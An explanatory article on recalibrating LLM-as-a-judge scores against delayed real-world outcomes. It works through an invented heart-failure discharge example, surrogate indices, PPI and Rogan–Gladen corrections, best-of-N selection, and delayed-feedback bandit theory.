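# Recalibrating AI judges against real-world outcomes that arrive late

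## What it means to check an AI judge against later results

A learned judge is an AI model that scores the output of another AI system. Developers use such judges to compare and train systems. In many fields the result that matters, called a late outcome, comes long after the score. Examples are whether a patient recovers or returns to hospital, whether a second laboratory reproduces an experiment's result, and whether a forecast comes true. To check a judge against late outcomes, developers keep its scores and compare each one with what later happened. They can then correct for the judge's errors, either by converting its scores into the results that have tended to follow them or by changing the judge itself.

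Checking a fast AI judge against later results is interesting mostly because it might speed up learning. AI systems learn quickly when a machine can check an answer at once, and slowly or not at all when the check takes years. A fast judge corrected by slow results might bring some of that quick learning to medicine or science, though learning there might still go only as fast as the results arrive.

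### Why developers use judges

A computer program passes or fails its tests in seconds, but nobody can test a treatment plan or an idea for a research project that way. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes a general rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable if everyone agrees what a good solution looks like, and if a check takes a few seconds, can run on many solutions at once, and tracks quality closely. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, to use Wei's example, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

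Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), said that an AI can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automated reward for each. None of these conditions is met when the task involves a patient.

Experts can grade a plan before the patient's outcome is known, but doing so is expensive and slow, as Dev, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026). So developers give a language model the plan and the grading criteria, and use its score instead. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier work in which strong judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. It also reports that the order in which a judge receives two answers can sway its verdict, and that judges tend to favour text like their own.

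### How a list of criteria becomes a training signal

A rubric reward is a training reward computed from a judge's verdicts on a list of written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion j a weight wⱼ and had the judge mark it cⱼ = 1 if the answer met it and 0 if not. The reward is then the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

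In an invented case, an AI system drafts a discharge plan for a 71-year-old woman leaving hospital after treatment for heart failure. Her doctors want to know whether she will stay out of hospital for the next 30 days. The rubric has four criteria, weighted as Gunjal and colleagues weighted theirs.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose of the drug that clears excess fluid (essential) | 1.0 | yes |
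| Avoids painkillers that worsen heart failure (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes |
| Books a clinic visit within seven days (important) | 0.7 | yes |
| Explains salt limits in plain words (optional) | 0.3 | no |

The plan earns 2.6 of a possible 2.9, a reward of 0.90.

To train a model on such rewards, Gunjal and colleagues had it write 16 answers to each prompt. A second model graded the answers, and the training algorithm shifted the first model towards those that scored better than the rest of their group. A programming task with a test suite fits the same formula, with a single criterion of weight 1. Much of the appeal is that developers can use the training methods they built for code on treatment plans without modifying them.

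The best version showed the judge all the criteria and asked for one overall grade, without adding up weights. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it beat training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 grades by up to 31% in relative terms. But the same model gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to that one judge. There was also a gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which is harder to explain this way because those questions have an answer key.

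### The five steps of the loop

Nothing so far involves the woman herself. The loop that would bring her in has five steps.

1. Score now. On 1 March the judge gives her plan 0.90, and the ward can act on the score the same day.
2. Store the score with the case. The hospital files the number with the plan, the facts that the judge had about her, the date, and the versions of the judge, the rubric and the system that wrote the plan. Without the versions, nobody could later work out whose error it was.
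3. Wait. Here that means 30 days; for a research idea it could mean years.
4. Match the outcome to the score. On 13 March she comes back with fluid on her lungs, and the hospital enters a 0 beside the 0.90.
5. Recalibrate or retrain.

One readmission proves very little, because patients with excellent plans sometimes return to hospital too. The fifth step therefore needs a batch of cases, and its size depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose the hospital has 200 stored plans with scores near 0.90, and 150 of those patients stayed out of hospital. Recalibration leaves the judge unchanged and learns a map from its scores to expected outcomes, so a raw score of 0.90 now means a 75% chance of staying out.

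Retraining changes the judge's weights, prompt or criteria. If doctors reviewing the readmissions find that many patients had put on weight for days before anyone noticed, the developers might add an essential criterion that the plan should require daily weighing. The woman's plan, which did not mention daily weighing, would then score 2.6 out of 3.9, or 0.67.

The original 0.90 meant that the plan had met 90% of the weighted criteria. It is easy to misread as a probability, but nobody had yet measured how often patients with such plans did well.

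### Calibration and discrimination

Once the outcomes are known, we can check a judge's scores for two separate failures, poor calibration and poor discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if the judge gives each patient in a group a 75% chance of staying out of hospital, about 75% of them should do so. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to cases that turn out well than to cases that turn out badly.

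The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Lower is better. Here are four invented predictions that a patient will stay out of hospital:

| Patient | Stated chance | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | stayed out (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | stayed out (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.6 | readmitted (0) | 0.36 |
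| D | 0.3 | readmitted (0) | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. More than two thirds of that comes from patient C.

Now suppose a judge had predicted 50% for all four patients. Two of the four stayed out, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and its Brier score is 0.25, as it always is for a constant 50%. Another judge might have predicted 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. It ranked the patients correctly, but its Brier score is about 0.47, much worse than the first judge's.

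Recalibration can correct the overconfident judge's scores by using a map that lowers them to match how often the predicted outcomes occurred. It cannot help the judge that gave 50% every time, because a map cannot separate four identical scores. More generally, a map that preserves the order of scores corrects calibration without changing discrimination. A training algorithm that favours the best of 16 answers responds mainly to their order, so recalibration alone may help someone reading a judge's scores more than a model learning from them.

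A judge could rank these four patients correctly just by noticing who was sickest. But in training it has to rank 16 plans for the same patient. She will follow at most one of them, so the rest will never have outcomes to check the ranking against.

### Agreement with experts is a different check

Most work presented as validating a judge compares it with human raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Where researchers had checked a judge against people, its alignment with expert judgments was often moderate to strong, but it varied considerably by task. A common standard is that the judge should agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five domain experts relabelled samples of the judges' decisions without seeing the original labels, and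 the judges met that standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge's rate is 54% to 80%, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even a large, clean result showing that a judge agrees with experts would not test the judge against the late outcome. Suppose cardiologists give their highest ratings to long, thorough discharge plans, and the judge agrees every time. If patients stop reading after the first page, the cardiologists and the judge are both wrong about these plans despite their perfect agreement.

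Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, described the same problem between models. A judge that shares its training data with the system it grades also shares that system's gaps, so agreement statistics cannot be used to distinguish accurate evaluation from what they call "shared ignorance". Of the 49 studies they examined, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. None of the 49 studies tested whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time.

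The human ratings can also be weak. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three AI judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each AI judge correlated only weakly with the average human score. The paper concludes that reliable ratings are not necessarily valid, which seems right, although the average score of people who disagree that much is a weak standard to measure judges against. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if raters hold no real view on some content, high agreement with them is meaningless.

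An expert can be right even when the outcome suggests otherwise. A treatment plan that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction may turn out fine by luck, and a cardiologist who marks it down is still correct. Outcomes are noisy and arrive late, but they can reveal errors without relying on the opinions of judges or raters, which no panel can do.

### The speed limit

In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known argument about how much this lateness matters: the external world limits the speed of AI innovation. By innovation they meant building applications that people can use. They distinguished this from inventing new AI methods, which they accept has been rapid.

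Narayanan and Kapoor's main example compares two feedback loops. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the technology. That took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will need experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy, to gain knowledge that nobody has yet. They see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition because of the social costs" of such experiments. They add that societies probably will not, and should not, let these experiments grow rapidly for the sake of AI development, so their claim is partly a recommendation.

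In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that many of the limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary in the newsletter Second Thoughts that both men reviewed in draft, explained that each round of progress therefore has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It also raised the objection that skills learned in fast domains such as coding might transfer to slow ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan granted that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count as evidence against the thesis, as would truly convincing simulations. An AI judge that predicted outcomes well would be a modest simulation of that sort, though he did not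 make the comparison.

The essay mentions language models as judges only as a safety tool for vetting an AI system's proposed actions. A paper from the same group five months earlier was more specific. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) grouped model judges with unit tests as imperfect verifiers, meaning checks that let some wrong answers through. The researchers ran a fuller, hidden set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often, and generating more attempts could not remove the false passes. The experiments covered only unit tests, but an AI judge closely resembles the ordinary tests, and the late outcome resembles the hidden ones. Extra computing power will find more plans that the judge approves without showing which of them would fail.

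Narayanan later raised a different objection in his July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* He noted that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and predicted that evaluation would resist automation. He also called automated peer review a trap because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. Better calibration would not address that concern about control.

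The argument can be read in two ways for learned judges. On the hopeful reading, late outcomes restore real feedback. A few hundred matched cases correct the judge, the corrected judge scores millions of new plans in seconds, and a model trained on those scores learns indirectly from patients. On the sceptical reading, the system can learn no faster than outcomes arrive. The judge gains no new information about patients between batches of results, so extra training only fits the model more closely to what the judge learned from earlier patients, including any errors.

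Both readings accept that the woman's 30-day result takes 30 days to arrive. Few would dispute that her result applies to the next patient with a similar plan. The readings differ over whether it also applies to a newer system's plans when those plans are unlike any that earlier patients have tried.

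## Correcting a judge's scores with a small sample of outcomes

The most developed method for correcting AI judges adapts the surrogate index, a tool economists use to predict a programme's late effects from its early ones. Such predictions help governments that have to decide whether to continue a job-training programme, often years before its effects on people's careers are known. Like the surrogate index, the method assumes that a relationship learned on old cases still holds for new ones, and the hopeful and sceptical readings disagree about this assumption.

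### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumour size does for survival in some cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates by using two incomplete sets of records. One comes from an experiment, where researchers know who received the treatment and how they fared early on, but not the late outcome. The other contains early and late outcomes for other people, but no information about treatment. From this second set the researchers learn the average late outcome Y for people with given surrogates S and background facts X:

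μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate μ for everyone in the experiment. The gap between the treated and untreated averages is their estimate of the late effect.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

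The method assumes that treatment is as good as random among people with the same background. It also assumes that the two sets of records are comparable, meaning that people with the same surrogates and background have the same late outcomes on average in both. The hardest assumption to defend is surrogacy, which says that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. It would fail if, for example, smaller classes raised earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure. Surrogacy can't be tested with these records, because they include no one whose treatment and late outcome are both known.

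Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. They hid the late results for one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments for three others. An index built from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments came close to Riverside's actual long-run effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. They propose a library of such indices. Researchers would wait nine years to establish one for job training, and could then evaluate similar programmes in 18 months.

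A company with many past experiments can check whether changes that raised the surrogate also tended to raise the outcome, a property called trial-level surrogacy. It can also check whether the surrogate leads to the same decisions as the outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared Netflix launch decisions based on an index from two weeks of data with decisions based on two months of results. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also passed on the two-month results, but the index missed 35% of the changes that those results supported. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week experiments to make up for the misses, which may be worthwhile because each one is so much shorter.

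Using early results without the prediction step can be much less helpful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue, but policies optimised directly on early revenue did not detectably beat existing practice.

The index can overstate late effects if something unmeasured affects both the early and the late outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes. A change may even raise early engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

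### Turning scores into expected outcomes

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a judge's score as the surrogate. Unlike a pupil's reading ability, which helps her graduate, a judge's score for a discharge plan doesn't help the patient recover. The score and the outcome are two measurements of the same plan. The paper therefore drops the requirement that the surrogate carry the whole effect and requires only that corrected scores be right on average for each system, which developers can check.

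The correction starts from a small random sample of cases with oracle labels, the slow or expensive measurements that developers treat as the truth. An oracle label may be a late outcome, an expert's rating or just a stronger model's score, and the arithmetic is the same for all three.

The next step is isotonic regression, which fits the labels as a function of the score by minimizing squared error while requiring that the fitted value never decrease as the score increases. Suppose a hospital knows the 30-day results for 200 discharge plans, 40 at each of five scores.

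| Judge's score | Patients who stayed out | Share | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 0.80 | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The shares rise with the score except between 0.60 and 0.70, where they fall. With 40 patients in each row, that dip is probably noise. Isotonic regression merges the two rows, assigns both the average of their shares, 0.625, and leaves the other rows unchanged. The fitted values average 0.64, equal to the share of all 200 patients who stayed out, whereas the judge's raw scores average 0.70.

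The hospital then tries a new version of the system. Of its plans, 10% score 0.60, 20% score 0.70, 30% score 0.80 and 40% score 0.90, for an average of 0.80. On the raw scores, the new version is ten points better than the old one. Replacing each score with its fitted value lowers the average to about 0.70 and the expected gain to six points.

The hospital has no data for fitting the map outside the range of scores it has labelled. If the new version wrote plans scoring 0.98, isotonic regression would give them 0.75 as well, because the curve stays flat past its last point. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a warning when more than 5% of a system's scores fall outside the labelled range. A model trained to raise its scores is especially likely to score outside that range.

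Judges also have biases that can't be corrected using the score alone. Many score long answers higher, so a rambling plan and a concise one may both get 0.90 even though patients do better with the concise one. Landesberg and Narayan's preferred version therefore first fits a flexible curve that predicts the label from the score and other facts, such as the length of the answer. It then ranks the cases by that prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks. This version can give the two plans different expected outcomes even though their scores are identical.

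### The transport audit

The hospital learned its map from the old version's plans. To find out whether the map also fits the new version's, it needs fresh outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan call this check a transport audit. For each new system, developers label a few cases and test whether the average error is zero:

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

Here f is the fitted map, and Y − f is the actual outcome minus the map's prediction. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each system, and the same check can be repeated for each new time period or group of users.

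Suppose the hospital follows 200 patients who went home with the new version's plans. The map predicts that 70% will stay out of hospital, but only 116 (58%) do. The average error is −0.12, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.05 if we take the map as exact. The interval excludes zero, so the map fails the audit. The new version looked ten points better on raw scores and six points better after correction, but it is probably no better than the old one.

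The hospital could subtract 0.12 from the new version's average or refit the map with data from the new patients. Landesberg and Narayan's default is to stop quoting absolute values for that system until developers refit the map.

If the hospital had followed only 50 patients and seen the same 58%, the interval would have run from about −0.26 to +0.02, and the new version would have passed. Passing a small audit is therefore weak evidence when each label is a yes or a no. Even passing a large audit shows only that the errors average out. The map could predict outcomes that are too good for frail patients and too bad for healthy ones, and still have an average error of zero. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest separate audits for subgroups. Each audit needs its own labels and, at the hospital, takes at least 30 days.

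### Why the intervals depend on the labels

An estimate also needs an accurate margin of error. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions, and its coverage is the proportion of repetitions in which it actually does. If the hospital scores 100,000 plans and treats the fitted map as exact, its interval will be too narrow, because the map came from 200 patients and another 200 would have given a different one.

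Landesberg and Narayan deal with this in two ways. They add the average error on the labelled cases to the average corrected score:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ))

There are n scored cases and m labelled ones. The map f₋ⱼ is fitted without case j or the others in its group, so no case helps to predict itself. The interval comes from redrawing the data at random 2,000 times, refitting the map each time and measuring how much the estimate moves. In the experiments, intervals that treated the map as exact covered the true value between 15% and 52% of the time. The full procedure raised coverage to about 95%.

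When only 5% of 1,000 cases had labels, uncertainty about the map from judge scores to outcomes made up about 90% of the total variance. Scoring more answers hardly helps at that point. If a hospital has only 200 patient outcomes, having its judge score a million plans will barely improve its estimate of how patients fare.

### What the test showed

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. Five systems answered every prompt. Three used the same Llama model, one of them with a different random seed and another with different instructions. The fourth used a larger Llama model, and the fifth was designed to give unhelpful answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that cost about a sixteenth as much as the oracle.

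With labels for 5% of the prompts, about 250, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all the sample sizes and label fractions tested, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly. Ranking was not a hard test, though, because the uncorrected judge already ordered 91% correctly and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system.

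The correction improved absolute values much more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in a system's average fell from 0.083 to 0.026. Intervals built from raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

Four systems, including the one that supplied the map, had the same kind of relationship between score and label. The unhelpful system failed its audit with an average error of −0.31, meaning its corrected scores were far too high. It still came last, so the error did not change the ranking.

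In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own code with an average error of −0.065. An error this small is easy to miss without an audit, but it can reverse a close comparison.

The main test used GPT-5 as the oracle. It shows that the statistical method works, since a cheap model's scores and a few hundred of an expensive model's scores were enough to estimate the average score the expensive model would give. It does not show that either model's scores track real outcomes, and it used no late outcomes. The programming experiment was closer to a test against real outcomes because it used unit tests to determine which answers were correct. With labels for at least 10% of cases, correction cut the error by 32% to 84% for systems that passed the audit. But unit tests return their results in seconds. GPT-5's graded scores are also likely to be less noisy than readmissions,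 so 250 labels may give a much less precise estimate in a hospital.

### Two simpler corrections

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, needs no fitted curve. It takes the judge's average over all the cases and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

θ̂ = (average verdict on all cases) − (average of verdict minus label on labelled cases)

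If the judge approves 66% of plans, and its approval rate on the labelled sample is 6 percentage points higher than the share of plans that turn out well, the estimated success rate is 60%. PPI++ refines this method by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's scores don't help predict outcomes, λ is zero and the estimate is the plain average of the labels.

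The Rogan–Gladen correction dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, where a test with false alarms and missed cases gives a wrong count of how many people have a disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge approves a plan that turns out well, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a plan that turns out badly. If the true share of good outcomes is θ, the judge will approve a share

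p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and 66% of plans approved, θ is 0.36 / 0.60, or 60% again.

The methods agree here because the labelled sample resembles the cases the hospital wants to know about. Each method takes a different quantity from the sample and applies it to those cases. Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's average error, a recalibration map uses the outcome rate for each score, and Rogan–Gladen uses the judge's two error rates. The table applies three changes to the example, using a simple map with one value for approved plans and another for rejected ones.

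| Situation | True share | Prediction-powered | Recalibration map | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are a random sample | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hospital labels equal numbers of good and bad outcomes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| New system's plans are better | 70% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| New system's plans only look better (q₀ falls to 0.5) | 60% | 68% | 65% | 73% |

Rogan–Gladen remains accurate when the proportion of good outcomes changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with their own method by varying the share of positive labels in the calibration sample from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test data stayed near 51%. Their method's estimates were off by up to 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by no more than 0.007 on average.

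But when the judge approves a larger share of the new system's bad plans, Rogan–Gladen gives the worst estimate of the three. In the table's last two rows, the judge approves 72% and 74% of plans. The hospital can't tell from these rates that one system has improved and the other has only become better at getting the judge's approval. It would need outcomes from the new systems to tell them apart.

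Rogan–Gladen is also less precise than prediction-powered inference. Its formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero for a weak judge, so it magnifies small errors in the other numbers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that when the labelled cases are a random sample, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with about 40 to 50 labelled votes for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen.

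Chen and colleagues showed that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. For graded scores, PPI++ in effect fits a straight line, so fitting a curve can be more precise. This favours a recalibration map for a judge that gives scores such as 0.90, provided the labels are a random sample of the cases in question.

### How many labels a judge saves

All these methods need labels, so a hospital could instead average the labeled outcomes and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats that average, given the same number of labels and unlimited judged cases. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad cases, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to do better. Even at 90% accuracy, the correction helps only when the true share of good cases is between roughly 17% and 83%.

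PPI++ has no such threshold, because it can give a poor judge little weight. But it may not reduce the number of labels needed by much. Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that, with unlimited judged cases, a judge whose verdicts have correlation ρ with the outcome reduces that number by a fraction ρ². The reduction is 81% for a correlation of 0.9, but 9% for a correlation of 0.3, which would not be surprising for something as unpredictable as readmission.

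That saving applies when every new system gets its own sample of outcomes. Developers can save much more by learning the map from scores to outcomes once and reusing it for many systems, as Landesberg and Narayan did with their 250 labels. But they then assume that the old relationship holds for the new systems. The statistics therefore partly support both readings. A few hundred outcomes can correct millions of scores, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how closely those millions of cases match the few hundred.

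### Correcting averages does not improve selection

Everything so far concerns averages. Training and selection instead use a judge to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, and a correction that preserves the order of scores doesn't change which answer is picked. Isotonic regression can even lose information, because its curve has flat stretches. In the hospital's table, plans scoring 0.70 ranked above plans scoring 0.60 before the correction, but both score 0.625 after it.

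Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how badly a respectable-looking judge can choose. He took 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. The reference labels were quality scores stored with the dataset, so these were not late outcomes either. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of r = 0.47 with the labels, which many developers would accept. He then let the judge pick the best of the four answers and calculated

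recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best possible pick − random pick)

where each term is an average label. Recovery was 21%. The judge captured about a fifth of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and it chose the best answer 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

The correlation was misleading because most of it came from differences between prompts, which made up 81% of the variation in the labels. Some prompts get good answers from every system and others get poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between answers were ties.

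This is how one judge can be good at comparing systems and poor at comparing answers. Averaging over thousands of prompts largely cancels out its individual mistakes, but there is nothing to average when it chooses among four answers to one prompt.

Landesberg also applied the recalibration methods to five judges. The order-preserving map raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding answer length, which allows the correction to reorder answers, raised recovery by 2.6 points. But the judges then agreed with the labels 3.7 points less often about which of two answers was better. Length broke many ties, though not reliably in favour of the better answer. Covariates allow a correction to improve selection, but only if they carry information about which answer is better.

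Changing the judge had larger effects. On 500 of the prompts, recovery ranged from 19% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 69% with GPT-5.2. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But in a small trial of 40 prompts, recovery was lower when GPT-5 compared all the pairs among four answers (69%) than when it scored each answer separately (80%).

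Landesberg did not train a model on any of these scores. Recalibration could affect training somewhat differently from selection, because it changes the gaps between rewards, and many training algorithms use the size of those gaps as well as the order of the rewards. Recalibration still cannot make training favor an answer that the judge ranked lower.

To do that, developers have to add new information to the correction or retrain the judge, for example by adding the criterion for daily weighing. But a new criterion requires evidence about which feature of a plan affected its outcome, whereas a recalibration map requires only the success rate at each score.

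That evidence is hard to get from late outcomes. Landesberg could measure recovery because all four answers to each prompt had labels. A hospital, however, gets an outcome for only one plan per patient.

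## How delay, rare events and new models limit what the loop can learn

"Slow feedback" can mean three things. Each outcome may take a long time to arrive (delay). The event that matters may be rare, so most outcomes carry little information (rarity). Or developers may replace the judged system so often that the outcomes describe a version nobody uses any more (turnover). These problems need different remedies. For example, enrolling more hospitals brings in rare events faster but doesn't shorten a two-year wait for each outcome.

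### Delay on its own adds a fixed cost

If patients leave hospital every day, their 30-day results also arrive every day, starting a month after the first discharge. From then on, the hospital gets as many results per day as it would with no delay, but they are for patients discharged a month earlier.

Theorists measure the effect of delay using regret, the gap between how well a learner did and how well it would have done by making the best single choice throughout. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how delay affects regret in two kinds of problem. In a stochastic problem, each option has a fixed success rate. For example, one template for discharge plans might lead to readmission 20% of the time and another 25%, with neither rate changing from year to year. In an adversarial problem, the outcomes can follow any pattern, including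 one designed to mislead the learner.

In the stochastic case, delay only adds a term:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected peak number of cases on option i still waiting for a result. Suppose the hospital discharges ten patients a day, so about 300 are waiting at any time. If the worse template causes five extra readmissions per 100 patients, the delay adds at most 0.05 × 300 = 15 readmissions in total, whether the hospital continues for one year or ten.

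The proof uses a queue of results for each template. A learning algorithm written for instant feedback takes results from the queues as if they had just happened. When the algorithm chooses a template whose queue is empty, the hospital keeps using that template until a result comes in. This works because, with fixed success rates, one patient's result on a template is as informative as another's.

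In the adversarial case, that substitution fails. Joulani and colleagues instead run many copies of the algorithm, each of which waits for its own result before choosing again. With 300 results outstanding, they need 301 copies, and each copy learns from about one patient in 301. Regret typically grows with the square root of the number of cases, so splitting the cases this way multiplies total regret by √301, or about 17. They could not prove that a penalty this large was unavoidable when the learner sees results only for the option it chose. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) gives the rate that later work established, roughly √((K + d)T) for K options, a delay of d cases and T cases in all. With two templates and a delay of 300 patients, this rate is still about 12 times the rate without delay.

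A learner can also use the waiting time badly. In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) showed that a popular algorithm, which always picks the option with the most optimistic estimate, can incur the loss from delay once per option, because it keeps choosing the same doubtful option until results arrive. A method that tries all the remaining options in turn, and drops each one when the results show it is worse, incurs that loss roughly once in total. A hospital therefore has a reason to spread patients across several plausible templates while it waits.

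### When the timing of a result depends on the result

The reassuring stochastic result assumes that good and bad outcomes take equally long to arrive, but in medicine they often don't. The hospital learns of a readmission on the day it happens but can't count a patient as a success until day 30, so every known outcome among patients discharged last week is a failure.

Lancewicki and colleagues point out that this bias can make one option look better than it is and another look worse. A treatment whose side effects appear within days may look worse than one whose side effects take a year, even if the slower one harms more people. Their algorithm widens its margins of error to allow for missing results, so it waits longer. When delay and outcome are unrelated, the performance lost to delay depends on the median delay, so a few very late results make little difference. When they are related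 and two options differ by five percentage points, the guaranteed limit on that loss depends on how long 98.75% of the results take to arrive.

The hospital can avoid this by waiting until day 30 to count each patient, which gives every result the same delay. This doesn't work for survival time, because the delay is itself the outcome and results for the patients who do best arrive last. Theorists are still extending their work to cases like this. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) lets the payoff depend on facts about each case, and Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, gives guarantees that hold even if no results for the best option ever arrive.

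### Rare events take far more cases

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the plans its judge prefers prevent deaths. It gives half its patients the preferred plan and half another plan, and it hopes to see deaths within 30 days fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

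n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.015, n is about 10,800. The number rises steeply as the effect shrinks:

| Deaths fall from 2.0% to | Patients per group | Expected deaths, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 380 |
| 1.75% | 46,200 | 1,730 |
| 1.9% | 300,000 | 11,700 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. By comparison, detecting a fall in readmissions from 25% to 20% would take only about 1,100 patients per group, although the fall is proportionally smaller.

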